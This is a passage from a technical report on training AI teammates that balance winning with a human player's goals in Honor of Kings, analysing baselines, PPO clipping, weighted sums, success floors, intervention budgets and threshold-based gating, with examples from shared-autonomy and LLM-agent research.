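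*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that offsets also affect learning in ways that noise does not explain. If the offset is low, most outcomes look better than expected, so training reinforces whatever the agent just did. The agent then does it more often and has fewer chances to discover something better, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. If the offset is high, most outcomes look worse than expected, and the agent keeps trying alternatives.

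They isolated this effect with a choice among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They used two offsets equally far above and below the least noisy one, which made the two equally noisy. Some runs with the low offset settled on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the high offset reached the best action. They saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, where agents with the lowest offset got stuck and reached no goal.

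This could apply to RLHG, because its offset is never lower than HRE's if both are exact. RLHG averages over only the better actions, which cannot give a lower value than HRE's average over all of them. HRE's agent also seems to have settled on a policy too early. It followed its partner, the partner scored, and training reinforced this following behaviour.

However, an accurate version of HRE's own offset should have been high enough. In the same three-action test, every run that used the situation's value as its offset also reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this offset can guarantee convergence to the best policy for a related algorithm. These results come from much simpler problems and from *natural* policy gradient, a variant that Wukong does not use. Still, they suggest that HRE would have been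 at serious risk only if its estimate of the human value was too low.

HRE's estimate of the person's score may well have been too low early in training. RLHG trained its estimate for 12 hours before the agent started to change. The description of HRE includes no such stage, and HRE's value network learned while the agent was already changing. The human reward includes the hero's health and participation in fights, which count throughout the match, so the true human value was probably well above zero. If HRE's network initially predicted values near zero, almost everything the agent did would have seemed to help the person. The credit problem that Gao and colleagues describe would then have been real but temporary, though the agent might have learned bad habits before the network became accurate. In that case, the useful part of RLHG would be training the network in advance, and the gain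 network might be unnecessary.

### Clipped updates and older matches

Another possible explanation is the limit that the training algorithm puts on each update. Wukong and its successors use a version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which compares an action's new probability with its probability when the agent played the match. The algorithm stops raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. It also makes no update for an action with a negative advantage that has become more than three times as probable, because that update could be very large.

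An offset can change which of these limits applies. Suppose, in the same example, that the agent helps only 10% of the time. The average score is then 4.2, so HRE's advantages are +1.8 for helping and −0.2 for ignoring, while RLHG's are still 0 and −2. The first small update is the same for both. Once the probability of helping reaches 12%, the limit removes the +1.8 from HRE's updates, and only the −0.2 for ignoring still makes helping more likely. RLHG keeps its full −2, so for the rest of that round its updates push ten times as hard towards helping.

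When helping is already common, the effect reverses. If the agent helps 90% of the time, HRE's advantages are +0.2 for helping and −1.8 for ignoring. Once the probability of ignoring has fallen from 10% to 8%, neither method can discourage it further in that round. RLHG stops there because its advantage for helping is zero, while HRE's small positive advantage keeps raising the probability of helping. RLHG would therefore learn rare forms of help faster but take longer to make the agent use them every time. This resembles what happened with following, though in the real game the limits apply to the task and human advantages combined, and the task advantage may often determine the sign of the total.

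Some of the training data also comes from slightly older versions of the agent, because many machines play matches at once and store them for the learning program. Research on language models shows that the choice of offset can matter more in such cases. For models that learn from answers marked right or wrong, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives how raising the offset shifts weight from successes to failures. RLHG is an extreme case in the two-action example, with all the weight on ignoring and none on helping. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that when a model learns from another policy's data, shifting the offset can make it more cautious about actions that are rare in the data.

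The direction of the effect depends on the details of the algorithm. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses a method with a different kind of clipping. In that method, a higher offset makes the policy *more* deterministic, which is the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether clipping and older data favoured RLHG.

### Predictions in place of later rewards

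RLHG may also differ from HRE in a way that changes the average update. In a long match, an action's later consequences are hard to separate from everything else that happens. Wukong's algorithm therefore relies less on actual rewards the later they come, and more on the value network's predictions. It multiplies the discount factor by a second factor of 0.95, so the weight on actual rewards halves about every 13 steps instead of every 350, and predictions account for much of the return.

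These predictions concern later situations that the agent's action helps bring about, so they are not offsets, and it matters which network makes them. HRE's network estimates how well the person will do beside the current HRE agent. If that agent follows the person everywhere, the prediction includes the rewards from being followed. RLHG's frozen network estimates how well the person would do beside Wukong. If RLHG uses this network to complete its returns, it rewards the agent mainly for immediate help and for leaving the person in a good position to play with an agent that is trying to win. The agent would then have less incentive to learn to follow the person when following is worthwhile only if it continues for the rest of the match.

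The published algorithm doesn't specify which prediction completes the human return in the second stage, so this explanation is speculative. If it is right, RLHG's advantage comes from the frozen network, but not because subtracting the primitive value gives credit more fairly.

### Experiments that could settle it

The easiest test would need no further training. HRE and RLHG are both supposed to maximise the task reward plus twice the human reward, so researchers could calculate this total for the finished agents. If HRE's total is lower, its training got stuck on a worse policy. If it is higher, HRE's training worked as intended, and the reward itself favours following. This is possible even though RLHG did better on most of the measured goals, because participation earns reward throughout the match. Researchers would then need to change the human reward or reduce the balance weight. Gao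 and colleagues tried several balance weights for RLHG but report only one version of HRE, so a smaller weight might have improved HRE.

If HRE did get stuck, the most informative experiment would be to start it with a human value network trained in advance, as in RLHG's first stage, and let that network keep learning. If HRE then stopped trailing its partner, its poor early estimates would probably have caused the earlier lag.

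If it still failed, researchers could train two agents that differ only in the offset, using identical returns completed by the same predictions. One would subtract the ordinary human value, and the other would also subtract RLHG's extra amount. A large difference in win rate would show that the higher offset helps through noise, commitment or clipping, and repeating the comparison with looser clipping limits would help to separate these effects. If there was no difference, the main remaining explanation would be the source of the predictions, which researchers could test by completing RLHG's returns with a network that keeps learning instead of the frozen one.

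## Combining the two objectives: weights, floors and budgets

HRE and RLHG both combine the two objectives in a weighted sum. Designers can instead set a floor for task success, cap the agent's interventions (the times it replaces the person's action with its own), or give one objective strict priority. The table compares these four methods, assuming that training finds the best agent each one allows.

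| Form | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between task success and human goals | No other agent does better on one without doing worse on the other | How often the team wins |
| Floor | A minimum level of task success | Task success at or above the minimum, on average | How much the person gains |
| Cap on interventions | The number or share of the person's actions that the agent may replace | The person's other actions go through | How well the task goes |
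| Strict priority | An order of importance | The best possible result on the first objective | Whether the second objective gets anything |

### Choosing the balance weight

Gao and colleagues trained RLHG agents with a range of balance weights and tested them with the human model. As the weight rose, the human model did better on its personal goals and the team won less often. When the weight was too high, the win rate fell sharply and the MVP score also worsened. They chose a weight of 2 because it greatly improved the human goals with little effect on the win rate.

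The drop in the MVP score matters because players voted for this goal most. The score probably fell because players on a losing team die more and kill less. So even a player who doesn't care about winning might want the agent to give it some weight.

The effect of a balance weight of 2 depends on the scales of the two rewards. Here it doubles the value of a highlight to 4 points, the same as the task reward for destroying the enemy base. The agent won't necessarily give up a win for a double kill, because a winning team also earns task reward in many other ways. But the weight alone isn't enough to predict the win rate.

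Designers therefore have to train an agent with each weight and see how it behaves. For RLHG, each new weight requires repeating the 40-hour second stage of training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where each fixed set of weights needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. The alternative is to train a single model that takes the weights as an input. In a game, this could let players set the balance themselves.

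### Weighted sums in language-model agents

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on both task success and users' preferences. Its tasks were to find the functions in a program that needed changing to fix a bug, and to answer research questions by searching documents. The researchers made the requests deliberately vague, but the agent could question a simulated user, played by another language model, who knew the full request. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences about how to be asked, such as wanting short questions or none at all.

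The total reward was

R = task reward + effort reward + preference reward

The agent earned a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required extra work, such as inspecting the code. It earned another 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and lost points for violating it.

These bonuses and penalties act as weights on the two objectives, and some are large. If a user wants no questions, the agent loses a full point for asking, as much as it gains for solving the task. An agent that solves the task by asking one easy question gets 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05, and it would get at least as much by failing without asking, because it respected the preference. For this user, the preference has close to strict priority over task success.

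The table gives the results out of 100 for vague requests. The effort score is the share of sessions that required little effort from the user. The preference score is the share in which the agent respected the user's preference, counting only sessions where it asked something.

| Task | Training | Task score | Effort score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding code | None (original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
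| | Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| | All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| Research | None (original model) | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| | Task reward only | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| | All three rewards | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at respecting preferences than it was before training. Adding the two user rewards, for preferences and effort, fixed this. It lowered the task score by about half a point in finding code and didn't lower it in research. The loss was probably this small because good questions also help the agent complete a vague request. The user rewards conflicted more with each other than with the task reward. When finding code, an agent trained without the preference reward had an effort score of 87.15, almost 12 points higher than the agent trained on all three rewards.

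In a study, 33 people with programming experience rated the agent trained on all three rewards 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.45 for the original model. The study did not include the agent trained only on the task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the user rewards.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, had less success with a weighted sum. They rewarded an agent for the task and subtracted a weighted count of the times it asked a simulated user to check an answer. A higher weight reduced the demands on the user but also made the agent worse at the task.

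They then dropped this penalty and taught the agent better habits, such as revising its assumptions after a mistake and planning its questions. They kept only a small penalty for going to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. In one test, the agent had to work out a hidden mathematical function. It succeeded in 69% of cases and involved the user in 21% of its actions, compared with 53% and 38% for an agent trained with an earlier method. With the small penalty at its lowest setting, the agent succeeded in 73% of cases and involved the user in 24% of its actions; at the highest setting, the figures were 67% and 21%. Better training had improved the whole trade-off curve, and the penalty determined the agent's position on it.

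### Compromises that no weight selects

Some good compromises are out of reach of any weight. Here are three new invented agents, unrelated to those in the earlier table:

| Agent | Matches won per 100 | Player's personal score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 |
| B | 54 | 6.2 |
| C | 46 | 10 |

None of them is worse than another on both measures. With a weight of w on the personal score, their totals are

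A: 60 + 5w
B: 54 + 6.2w
C: 46 + 10w

B beats A only if w is above 5, and it beats C only if w is below about 2.1, so no weight puts B first. A has the highest total when w is below 2.8, and C has the highest when w is above that.

On a graph of wins against personal score, B lies below the straight line from A to C. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as well established that weighted sums find only the parts of the trade-off curve that bulge outwards. A designer who tried many weights in this example would get only A or C, and might never learn that B was possible. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that computing was wasted in a similar way, because many different weights led to solutions the researchers had already found.

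That paper also tests *Chebyshev scalarisation*, which chooses the agent whose largest shortfall from an ideal result is smallest. In the example, the ideal is 60 wins and a personal score of 10. Suppose one missing point of personal score counts as much as two missing wins. The largest shortfalls are then 10 for A, 7.6 for B and 14 for C, so this rule selects B. In the paper's experiments, the rule found compromises that weighted sums missed, but weighted sums were more effective in one experiment. Such rules are also harder to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that one attempt to combine them with PPO, the type of algorithm used to train Wukong, made the updates too noisy.

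### A floor under task success

Suppose the designer wants the highest personal score from an agent that wins at least 50% of matches. If one agent must play every match, the answer is B. If the designer may alternate between agents, there is a better answer, which is to use C in five matches out of seven (71%) and A in the rest:

matches won per 100 = (5/7 × 46) + (2/7 × 60) = 50
personal score = (5/7 × 10) + (2/7 × 5) ≈ 8.6

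Alternating can even outperform B. Using C in three out of seven matches gives the team the same 54% win rate as B, with an average personal score of 7.1 instead of 6.2.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) covers the general case, where weighted sums can reach every best compromise if agents may choose at random between actions, but can miss some if they may not. In the example, A and C tie when w is exactly 2.8, so every mixture of the two also ties. The weighted sum allows the mixture with 50% wins, but the reason to prefer it to the others comes from the floor.

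A common way to train an agent with a floor is to let the weight adjust itself:

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: human value + λ × (task success − floor)

The algorithm raises λ, the weight on task success, when the agent falls below the floor, and lowers it when the agent is above. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this can find an exact solution when the agent may choose from a general class of randomised policies. In the example, λ settles around 0.36, where A and C both score 8.6, the same as the best mixture. B scores only 7.6, so this method never selects it.

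Training can alternate between A and C. While the agent behaves like A, it wins 10 more matches per 100 than the floor requires, so λ falls. Once λ is low enough, the agent switches to C and wins 4 fewer per 100 than required, so λ rises until the agent switches back. Because λ falls two and a half times as fast as it rises, the agent spends about five sevenths of its time as C, which is the right mixture.

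At any given moment, however, the agent is either A or C. If the designer stops training at the wrong time and releases C, it will win only 46% of matches. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this pattern in an experiment and warns that if such a method is stopped at an arbitrary point, its current policy may not be close to the best. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), one method's final policy violated its constraint because of these swings, and the paper proposes two methods that damp them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead recalculates λ from scratch at every update, so that the agent respects the constraint throughout training. Whatever the method, it makes sense to test the finished agent against the floor before releasing it.

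### Leaving the person in control above the floor

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, used a floor to decide how much an automatic copilot should correct a pilot. The copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command, and training solves

minimise the average size of the correction, subject to average return > d

The return covers only what matters for any destination: not crashing, staying within bounds and, in one of the two simulators, saving fuel. The copilot is not given the pilot's destination. The designer has to choose the target d and build human models to train with. Schaff and Walter built theirs by imitating how 9 people flew in a lunar lander game and 14 in a drone simulator.

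Sixteen people then tested the lander. With the copilot, they landed successfully in 90% of attempts on average, significantly more than without it. The same copilot also helped them fly to a floating target, which it had not been trained to do. In the drone task, 11 of 16 people crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot often overrode their commands to keep the drone stable, and more flights ran out of time.

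In tests with simulated pilots, one pilot that often repeated its previous command by mistake reached the target in 67.6% of drone flights on its own and crashed in 23.4%. With a copilot trained for this kind of pilot, crashes fell to 0.8%, but the pilot reached the target in only 6.0% of flights. The floor protected the drone because crashes reduced the return. Only the preference for small corrections protected the pilot's goal of reaching the target, and even the smallest corrections that kept the drone safe were large enough to stop it from getting there.

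Ten small nudges also add as much to the average correction size as one correction ten times as large, but a pilot who dislikes constant interference might prefer the single large correction.

### Limiting the number of interventions

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, reversed the problem by maximising task success subject to a limit on how often the agent intervenes. They argue that choosing a target return requires a deep understanding of the task and the user, whereas people can more easily say how often they are willing to lose control.

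At each step, the agent sees the person's action and chooses its own. If the two actions differ, the agent has intervened and I is 1. Otherwise, I is 0. Tan and colleagues tested three ways of limiting interventions.

With a *hard budget*, the agent may intervene b times in an episode, such as one landing attempt. Each intervention uses up one unit, and the agent can see how many remain. Its reward at each step is

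r − λ if b = 0 and I = 1, and r otherwise

where r is the ordinary task reward. Once the budget runs out, the person's action goes through whatever the agent chooses. The penalty λ discourages the agent from relying on interventions it can no longer make.

With a *fixed penalty*, every intervention has a price:

reward = r − λI

This objective is a weighted sum of task success and the person's control. If λ, the penalty for intervening, is 2, the agent should intervene only when it expects to gain more than 2 points by doing so. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which stepping into water loses 10 points. When λ was high, the agent intervened only when the person was about to enter the water. At lower values, the agent also guided the person towards the goal.

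With a *self-adjusting penalty*, the designer sets a limit c on the share of steps with an intervention, and training solves

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: the expected sum of r + λ(c − I)

After each step, the algorithm updates the penalty:

λ ← λ − η(c − I)

where η is a small step size. If c is 0.1, each intervention raises λ by 0.9η, and each step without one lowers it by 0.1η. The penalty is therefore stable when the agent intervenes in one step out of ten.

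Tan and colleagues tested these methods with four simulated pilots in the lunar lander game and one simulated player in *Super Mario Bros.* They compared the methods with an earlier one that carries out the person's action unless it is much worse than the best action.

| Method | What the designer sets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget | Maximum number of interventions | About as good as the earlier method with three lander pilots, but extremely poor with the fourth |
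| Fixed penalty | Price of an intervention | Best reward with the fewest interventions; near-optimal play in *Super Mario Bros.* with interventions in 21% of steps |
| Self-adjusting penalty | Maximum share of steps with an intervention | High reward but also many interventions, even with a low limit |

The hard budget failed with a pilot that often repeated its previous action, because this pilot's flights took many more steps. A budget of 50 interventions covers a quarter of a 200-step flight but only a twentieth of a 1,000-step one. Limiting the share of steps on which the assistant intervenes avoids this problem.

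Tan and colleagues' results undermine their suggestion that setting the self-adjusting limit to 0.1 amounts to saying "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". They acknowledge that the method can't serve a user who wants very few interventions. In theory, λ should keep rising as long as the agent exceeds the limit, so training may have ended before the penalty was high enough.

The fixed penalty did best but was harder to set, because the right value depends on the scale of the task reward. The researchers tried 13 values between 0 and 50 for the lander. All the pilots were simulated, so the tests could not measure whether people enjoy the task more when the agent intervenes less.

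### Strict priority

Strict priority requires only a ranking of the two objectives, without an exchange rate or limit. It works in the coin scene, where the person's experience is needed only to break a tie.

When the two aims conflict, the same rule gives the person's own goals no weight. It selects A over B and C, and would do so even if A won only one more match in a thousand. Exact ties are also rare when an agent estimates its chances of winning with a neural network, so the second objective would hardly ever affect the choice.

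A more practical version treats every result above a threshold as equally good. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines an agent that rules out actions below a threshold on the first objective, then picks the remaining action that scores best on the second. With a threshold of a 50% win rate, this rule would select B from the three agents.

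However, when chance is involved, meeting the threshold at every step does not guarantee meeting it over the whole task. Suppose a delivery robot should succeed at least 80% of the time. The first half of its route succeeds 90% of the time. For the second half, it can choose a fast path that succeeds 85% of the time or a slow one that succeeds 95% of the time. At the halfway point, the fast path is above the threshold, so the robot takes it. Over the whole route, it succeeds only 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, whereas the slow path would have given 85.5%. When choosing a path, the robot has to account for the deliveries that fail before the halfway point, even though it never reaches the choice in those cases. RLHG's task gate, which switches between helping and winning during a match, also relies on a threshold.

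### Averages and single matches

The mixture of A and C wins 50% of matches on average, but only 46% of those played with C. Whether this breaks a promise to the player depends on how the designer mixes the agents. If the game picks an agent at random before each match, the player starts every match with a 50% chance of winning. If it permanently assigns C to five players out of seven, the average is still 50%, but those players always have a 46% chance.

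An average can also hide differences between players. In Gao and colleagues' tests with people, the stronger half of the participants won 46.7% of their matches with RLHG and the weaker half won 30%. The whole group won about 38%, so a floor of 38% on the group's win rate would not have helped the weaker players. A designer who wants to protect them has to set a floor for each group or each player.

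The personal score raises another problem because players experience it match by match. Suppose each agent gives the player the same score every time, and the player feels that any match below 6 is a waste of time. B never scores below 6, but the mixture does in two matches out of seven, even though its average of 8.6 is much higher than B's score. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes between judging the average outcome and averaging the judgements of each outcome. The two always agree for a weighted sum but can disagree when there is a threshold. For this player, the designer should judge each match separately and choose B.

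A designer can guarantee that something will hold in every match only if the agent controls it. Tan and colleagues' hard budget is such a guarantee, because the agent cannot exceed it in any episode. Even the best agent can't guarantee a win, because the other team is trying to win too.

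## Switching between the task and the person as the task goes well or badly

A balance weight fixes one compromise for the whole match, but how much helping the player hurts the team's chance of winning can change from minute to minute. A team that is far ahead may still win after a detour for the player's highlight, while the same detour could lose a close match. Gao and colleagues therefore gave RLHG a rule that switches it between helping the player and playing to win, depending on how well the match is going.

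### The rule and its threshold

The switch is the task gate, the input that distinguished matches with the human model from agent-only matches during training. Because the gate is only an input, a program can change it at any point in a match, and the same network then plays differently. The rule is

task gate = 1 (help the person) if V̄(s) > ξ, and 0 (pursue the task) otherwise

V̄(s) is the normalised output of Wukong's original value network, which estimates future task reward and was not trained on the human reward. The gate threshold, ξ (xi), lies between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.6, for example, the agent helps the player when V̄(s) is 0.7. If the team then loses a fight and V̄(s) drops to 0.5, the agent goes back to playing to win.

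Gao and colleagues tested a range of values for the threshold ξ with the human model. The agent always helps at ξ = 0 and never helps at ξ = 1. As ξ rose, the team won more often and the human model did worse on its personal goals. The researchers suggest setting ξ according to how much the player cares about winning. Changing ξ requires no further training, unlike changing the balance weight, so one agent could serve players with different preferences.

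The sweep shows that changing ξ changes how much the agent helps, but not that the agent helps at the right moments. Any rule that reduced help would probably produce the same pattern, even one that decided at random when to help. A fair test would compare the gate with an agent that helps just as often but at random moments. Gao and colleagues also report no value of ξ for their matches with people, so those matches can't show how well the rule works for real players.

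### A case where the rule works and one where it fails

Two invented examples show what the rule depends on. In both, a match is equally likely to be in either of two situations, and helping is worth 3 points to the player in each.

In the first example, helping cuts the team's chance of winning from 90% to 86% when it is ahead, and from 30% to 18% when it is behind. A threshold between the two situations makes the agent help only when the team is ahead, so the team wins (86 + 30) / 2 = 58% of matches. An agent that helped equally often but at random would win 56%.

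In the second example, the match is either close or almost lost. Helping cuts the chance of winning from 70% to 60% in a close match, and from 5% to 4% in an almost lost one. The gate makes the agent help only in close matches, where helping lowers the chance of winning by ten times as much. The team wins 32.5% of matches, but would win 37% if the agent helped only in the almost lost ones.

| When the agent helps | Wins, first example | Wins, second example | Player's average gain |
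|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Only in the better situation (the gate) | 58% | 32.5% | 1.5 |
| Only in the worse situation | 54% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Half the time, at random | 56% | 34.75% | 1.5 |
| Always | 52% | 32% | 3 |

On a graph of wins against the player's gain, random help lies halfway along the straight line from "never" to "always". The gate is above that line in the first example and below it in the second, so a badly timed gate can be worse than no timing rule.

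The second example is not a freak case. Suppose that helping always cuts the team's odds of winning by a third, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 6 to 1:

| Chance of winning without help | Chance with help | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.7% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 |

The same handicap reduces the chance of winning most when the result is in doubt, and little when the match is nearly decided either way. A single threshold that selects the nearly won matches can't also select the nearly lost ones without including everything in between.

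### Comparing the gain with the cost

A better rule follows from writing down what the designer wants. Let f(s) be how often situation s occurs, g(s) the player's gain from help in that situation, and c(s) the number of wins per 100 that the help costs. Let h(s) be 1 if the agent helps and 0 if it doesn't. If one point of personal score is worth w wins per 100, the total to maximise is

(wins without help) + Σ f(s) × h(s) × [w × g(s) − c(s)]

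Each situation contributes separately to the sum, so the agent should help whenever the bracket is positive:

help if w × g(s) > c(s)

In the two examples, g is always 3. If w is 2, help is worth 6 wins per 100, so the agent should help when it is ahead (4 wins lost per 100) and when the match is almost lost (1 lost), but not when the match is close (10 lost) or the team is behind (12 lost). A designer who would rather set a minimum win rate can raise w until the win rate falls to that minimum.

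This test does not use the chance of winning. A threshold on that chance gives the right answer only if the gain from help, relative to the loss it causes, rises steadily as the team's position improves.

In a real match, helping now also changes what happens later. The agent might end up far from the next fight, or the player might become strong enough to need less help. The gain and cost therefore have to cover the rest of the match:

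g(s) = Q_H(s, help) − Q_H(s, pursue the task)

c(s) = Q(s, pursue the task) − Q(s, help)

Q_H is the player's expected future score and Q is the team's chance of winning, in wins per 100, if the agent makes this choice now and follows the switching rule afterwards. RLHG's gain network learns only from positive gains, so it would overstate g(s) and could never show that an attempt to help had done harm. A designer would need separate predictions for the two settings of the gate.

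Biologists use a similar test, called Hamilton's rule, to explain when animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to robots:

r × B ≥ C

In biology, r is the relatedness of the two animals, B the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper. In Butler and Egerstedt's example, a lioness can save her sister's starving cub by giving up the equivalent of a quarter of a cub of her own. Her relatedness to the cub is at most a half, and ½ × 1 is more than ¼, so the rule favours feeding it. For robots, Butler and Egerstedt replace relatedness with the importance of the other robot's goal divided by the importance of the robot's own. They simulated two robots that had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other. When the goals were equally important, both robots gave way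 enough to get past. When one robot's goal mattered less, that robot backed up and took the longer detour.

Butler and Egerstedt point out that benefit and cost must be in the same units, and that this is awkward even in their simple example. In *Honor of Kings*, there is no natural way to express the value of a double kill in terms of a win, so the player or the designer has to set w. The gain may be easier to measure in other settings. For instance, *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents*, a 2023 paper on robots that are uncertain of their location, estimates the expected benefit of assisting a robot. It also cites earlier work that measures help by how much it reduces the cost of a person's plan.

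### Evidence from systems that call for help

Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested similar switching rules in systems that call on a stronger model when a task is going badly. These systems switch to raise task success rather than to serve a person's separate goals, but the results show when a threshold on expected success is a good way to decide when to switch.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied a small language model that carried out household tasks in a text simulation. The instructions were ambiguous, and people in the simulation could move objects around. At each step, the model could hand control to a better-trained one. A threshold rule did so when the predicted chance of success was low. Min and colleagues' own rule did so when

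extra chance of success > r × extra calls

where r is the price of a call, and the extra calls include any that this call makes necessary later. To estimate both sides, they recorded which situations followed one another with and without help, and then calculated the best rule for a given price. They could repeat this calculation for different prices in minutes, without collecting new data. Finally, they trained another language model to follow the rule in unfamiliar situations.

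| Rule for calling the better model | Tasks completed | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 |
| Threshold on expected success | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Gain against cost | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

These results are for the harder type of task. The threshold rule completed only two fewer of the 40 test tasks than random calling, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain-against-cost rule completed eight more than the threshold rule with the same number of calls. In a simpler set of pick-and-place tasks, a more generous threshold did much better, completing 57.5%, but needed 3.2 calls per task. The gain-against-cost rule completed 60% with half as many calls.

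Min and colleagues predicted well which tasks the small model would fail, but the threshold rule went wrong because it used those predictions without accounting for what a call would change.

A threshold did much better in *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). A fast robot controller handed over to a slower agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when its predicted chance of success was low, and took control back when the prediction rose again. With the slower agent handling 30% of the decisions, this cut failures by 57.6% on a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 16.3% when the agent was called at random for the same share of decisions.

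The difference probably comes from how closely the benefit of switching followed the chance of success. Under the hardest conditions, the fast controller succeeded 3.1% of the time and the slower agent 82.4%. Under the easiest, they succeeded 90.8% and 96.5%. Switching therefore added about 79 percentage points where expected success was lowest and about 6 where it was highest, so a threshold selected roughly the same moments as a direct comparison of switching's benefits and drawbacks would have. Gao and colleagues do not report how the player's gain or the loss in wins varies with the normalised value, so there is no comparable reason to trust a threshold in *Honor of Kings*.

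### Value is not the chance of winning

Even when a threshold on the chance of winning would work, RLHG's gate instead uses Wukong's value, which covers every item in the task reward, not just winning. If the enemy base will fall in 2,000 steps, discounting reduces the 4 points for destroying it to 4 × 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.07, while a kill in the next few steps counts for almost a full point. The value may therefore be high because the team is about to win a fight, even if the team is losing the match.

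The value can also be misleading near the end of a match. A team about to destroy the enemy base has little time left to collect other rewards, so its value could be lower than that of a team with a smaller lead and ten minutes left to play. The gate might then switch help off just when the team is about to win.

The make-up of the team also biases the value network's predictions. The network learned from teams of only Wukong agents, so it predicts what such a team would earn from the current situation. This prediction is likely to be too high when the team includes a weaker player or agents that spend some of their time helping. The agent may then help in matches that are less secure than they seem. Tests with the human model would understate this error for weaker players, because the model plays at the level of the top 1%.

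Finally, Wukong's value network receives information the players don't have, such as the positions of hidden opponents. This is harmless in training, when the network only helps to evaluate past actions. But if the same information controls the gate during a match, the agents' behaviour can depend on an ambush that nobody on their team has seen. A player might learn to read a sudden loss of help as a warning. A designer could avoid this by training a separate predictor only on information the players can see.

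A designer can check whether ξ is misleading by taking all the moments when it was close to, for example, 0.7 and calculating the share of those matches the team won. If that share differs between early and late moments, or between strong and weak players, the same ξ corresponds to different chances of winning.

Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their predictor on whether attempts succeeded or failed. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 3.1%, compared with 16.4% to 27.5% for four other methods. Their threshold is therefore the lowest chance of success at which the fast controller keeps control. A predictor trained on wins and losses could give ξ a similar meaning in *Honor of Kings*, although it still wouldn't measure how helping the person affects the chance of winning.

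### Help that disappears when the player is losing

When the team falls behind, the gate withdraws the agents' help with a player's personal goals, even though these may be all the player can still achieve. In the almost-lost match of the second example, the agent does not give the player 3 points, because doing so would lose one win in a hundred.

Weaker players would probably lose the most help. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the weaker half of the participants won only 34% of their matches with Wukong agents as teammates, compared with 52% for the stronger half. If weaker players spend more time behind, they get less help at any given ξ. With the gate at 0, the agents should also play much like Wukong, and one participant complained that Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

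The average personal score can hide this problem, because generous help in matches that are going well offsets the lack of it in others. Designers should therefore compare the share of time the gate is at 1 between won and lost matches, and between players of different skill.

One remedy is to add a low threshold, so that the agent helps when, for example, the chance of winning is above 80% or below 10%. This fits the pattern in which help does the most harm in close matches. But it relies on accurate predictions when the chance of winning is low, since an agent that gives up too early will lose matches the team could still have won. It also gives a player who mainly wants highlights a reason to let the team fall behind. Another remedy is to set ξ separately for each skill group, so that weaker players get as much help as stronger ones.

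### Rapid switching

A single threshold can make the agent switch back and forth. Suppose the value is just above ξ and the agent starts to help. Helping makes the team's position slightly worse, so the value drops below ξ and the agent returns to playing to win. When the position improves, the agent starts helping again. Stopping halfway can be worse than not helping at all, because if the agent escorts the player to a monster and leaves before the fight, the team has lost the agent's time and the player may still not get the monster.

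Min and colleagues saw this with their threshold rule. Each call to the better model briefly raised the expected success, so the weaker model took over again, got into difficulty again and triggered another call. In the run they illustrate, this cycle kept the model in situations with a low chance of success, while a run with calls at random moments completed the task.

Separate thresholds for starting and stopping reduce the problem. Suppose the normalised value takes these six readings in a row:

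0.66, 0.59, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.54

With a single threshold of 0.60, the agent switches between helping and playing to win five times. If it starts helping above 0.65 and stops below 0.55, it helps from the first reading until the last and switches once. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. Li and colleagues used it in their robots, where the fast controller's confidence had to be 5 percentage points higher to regain control than to keep it.

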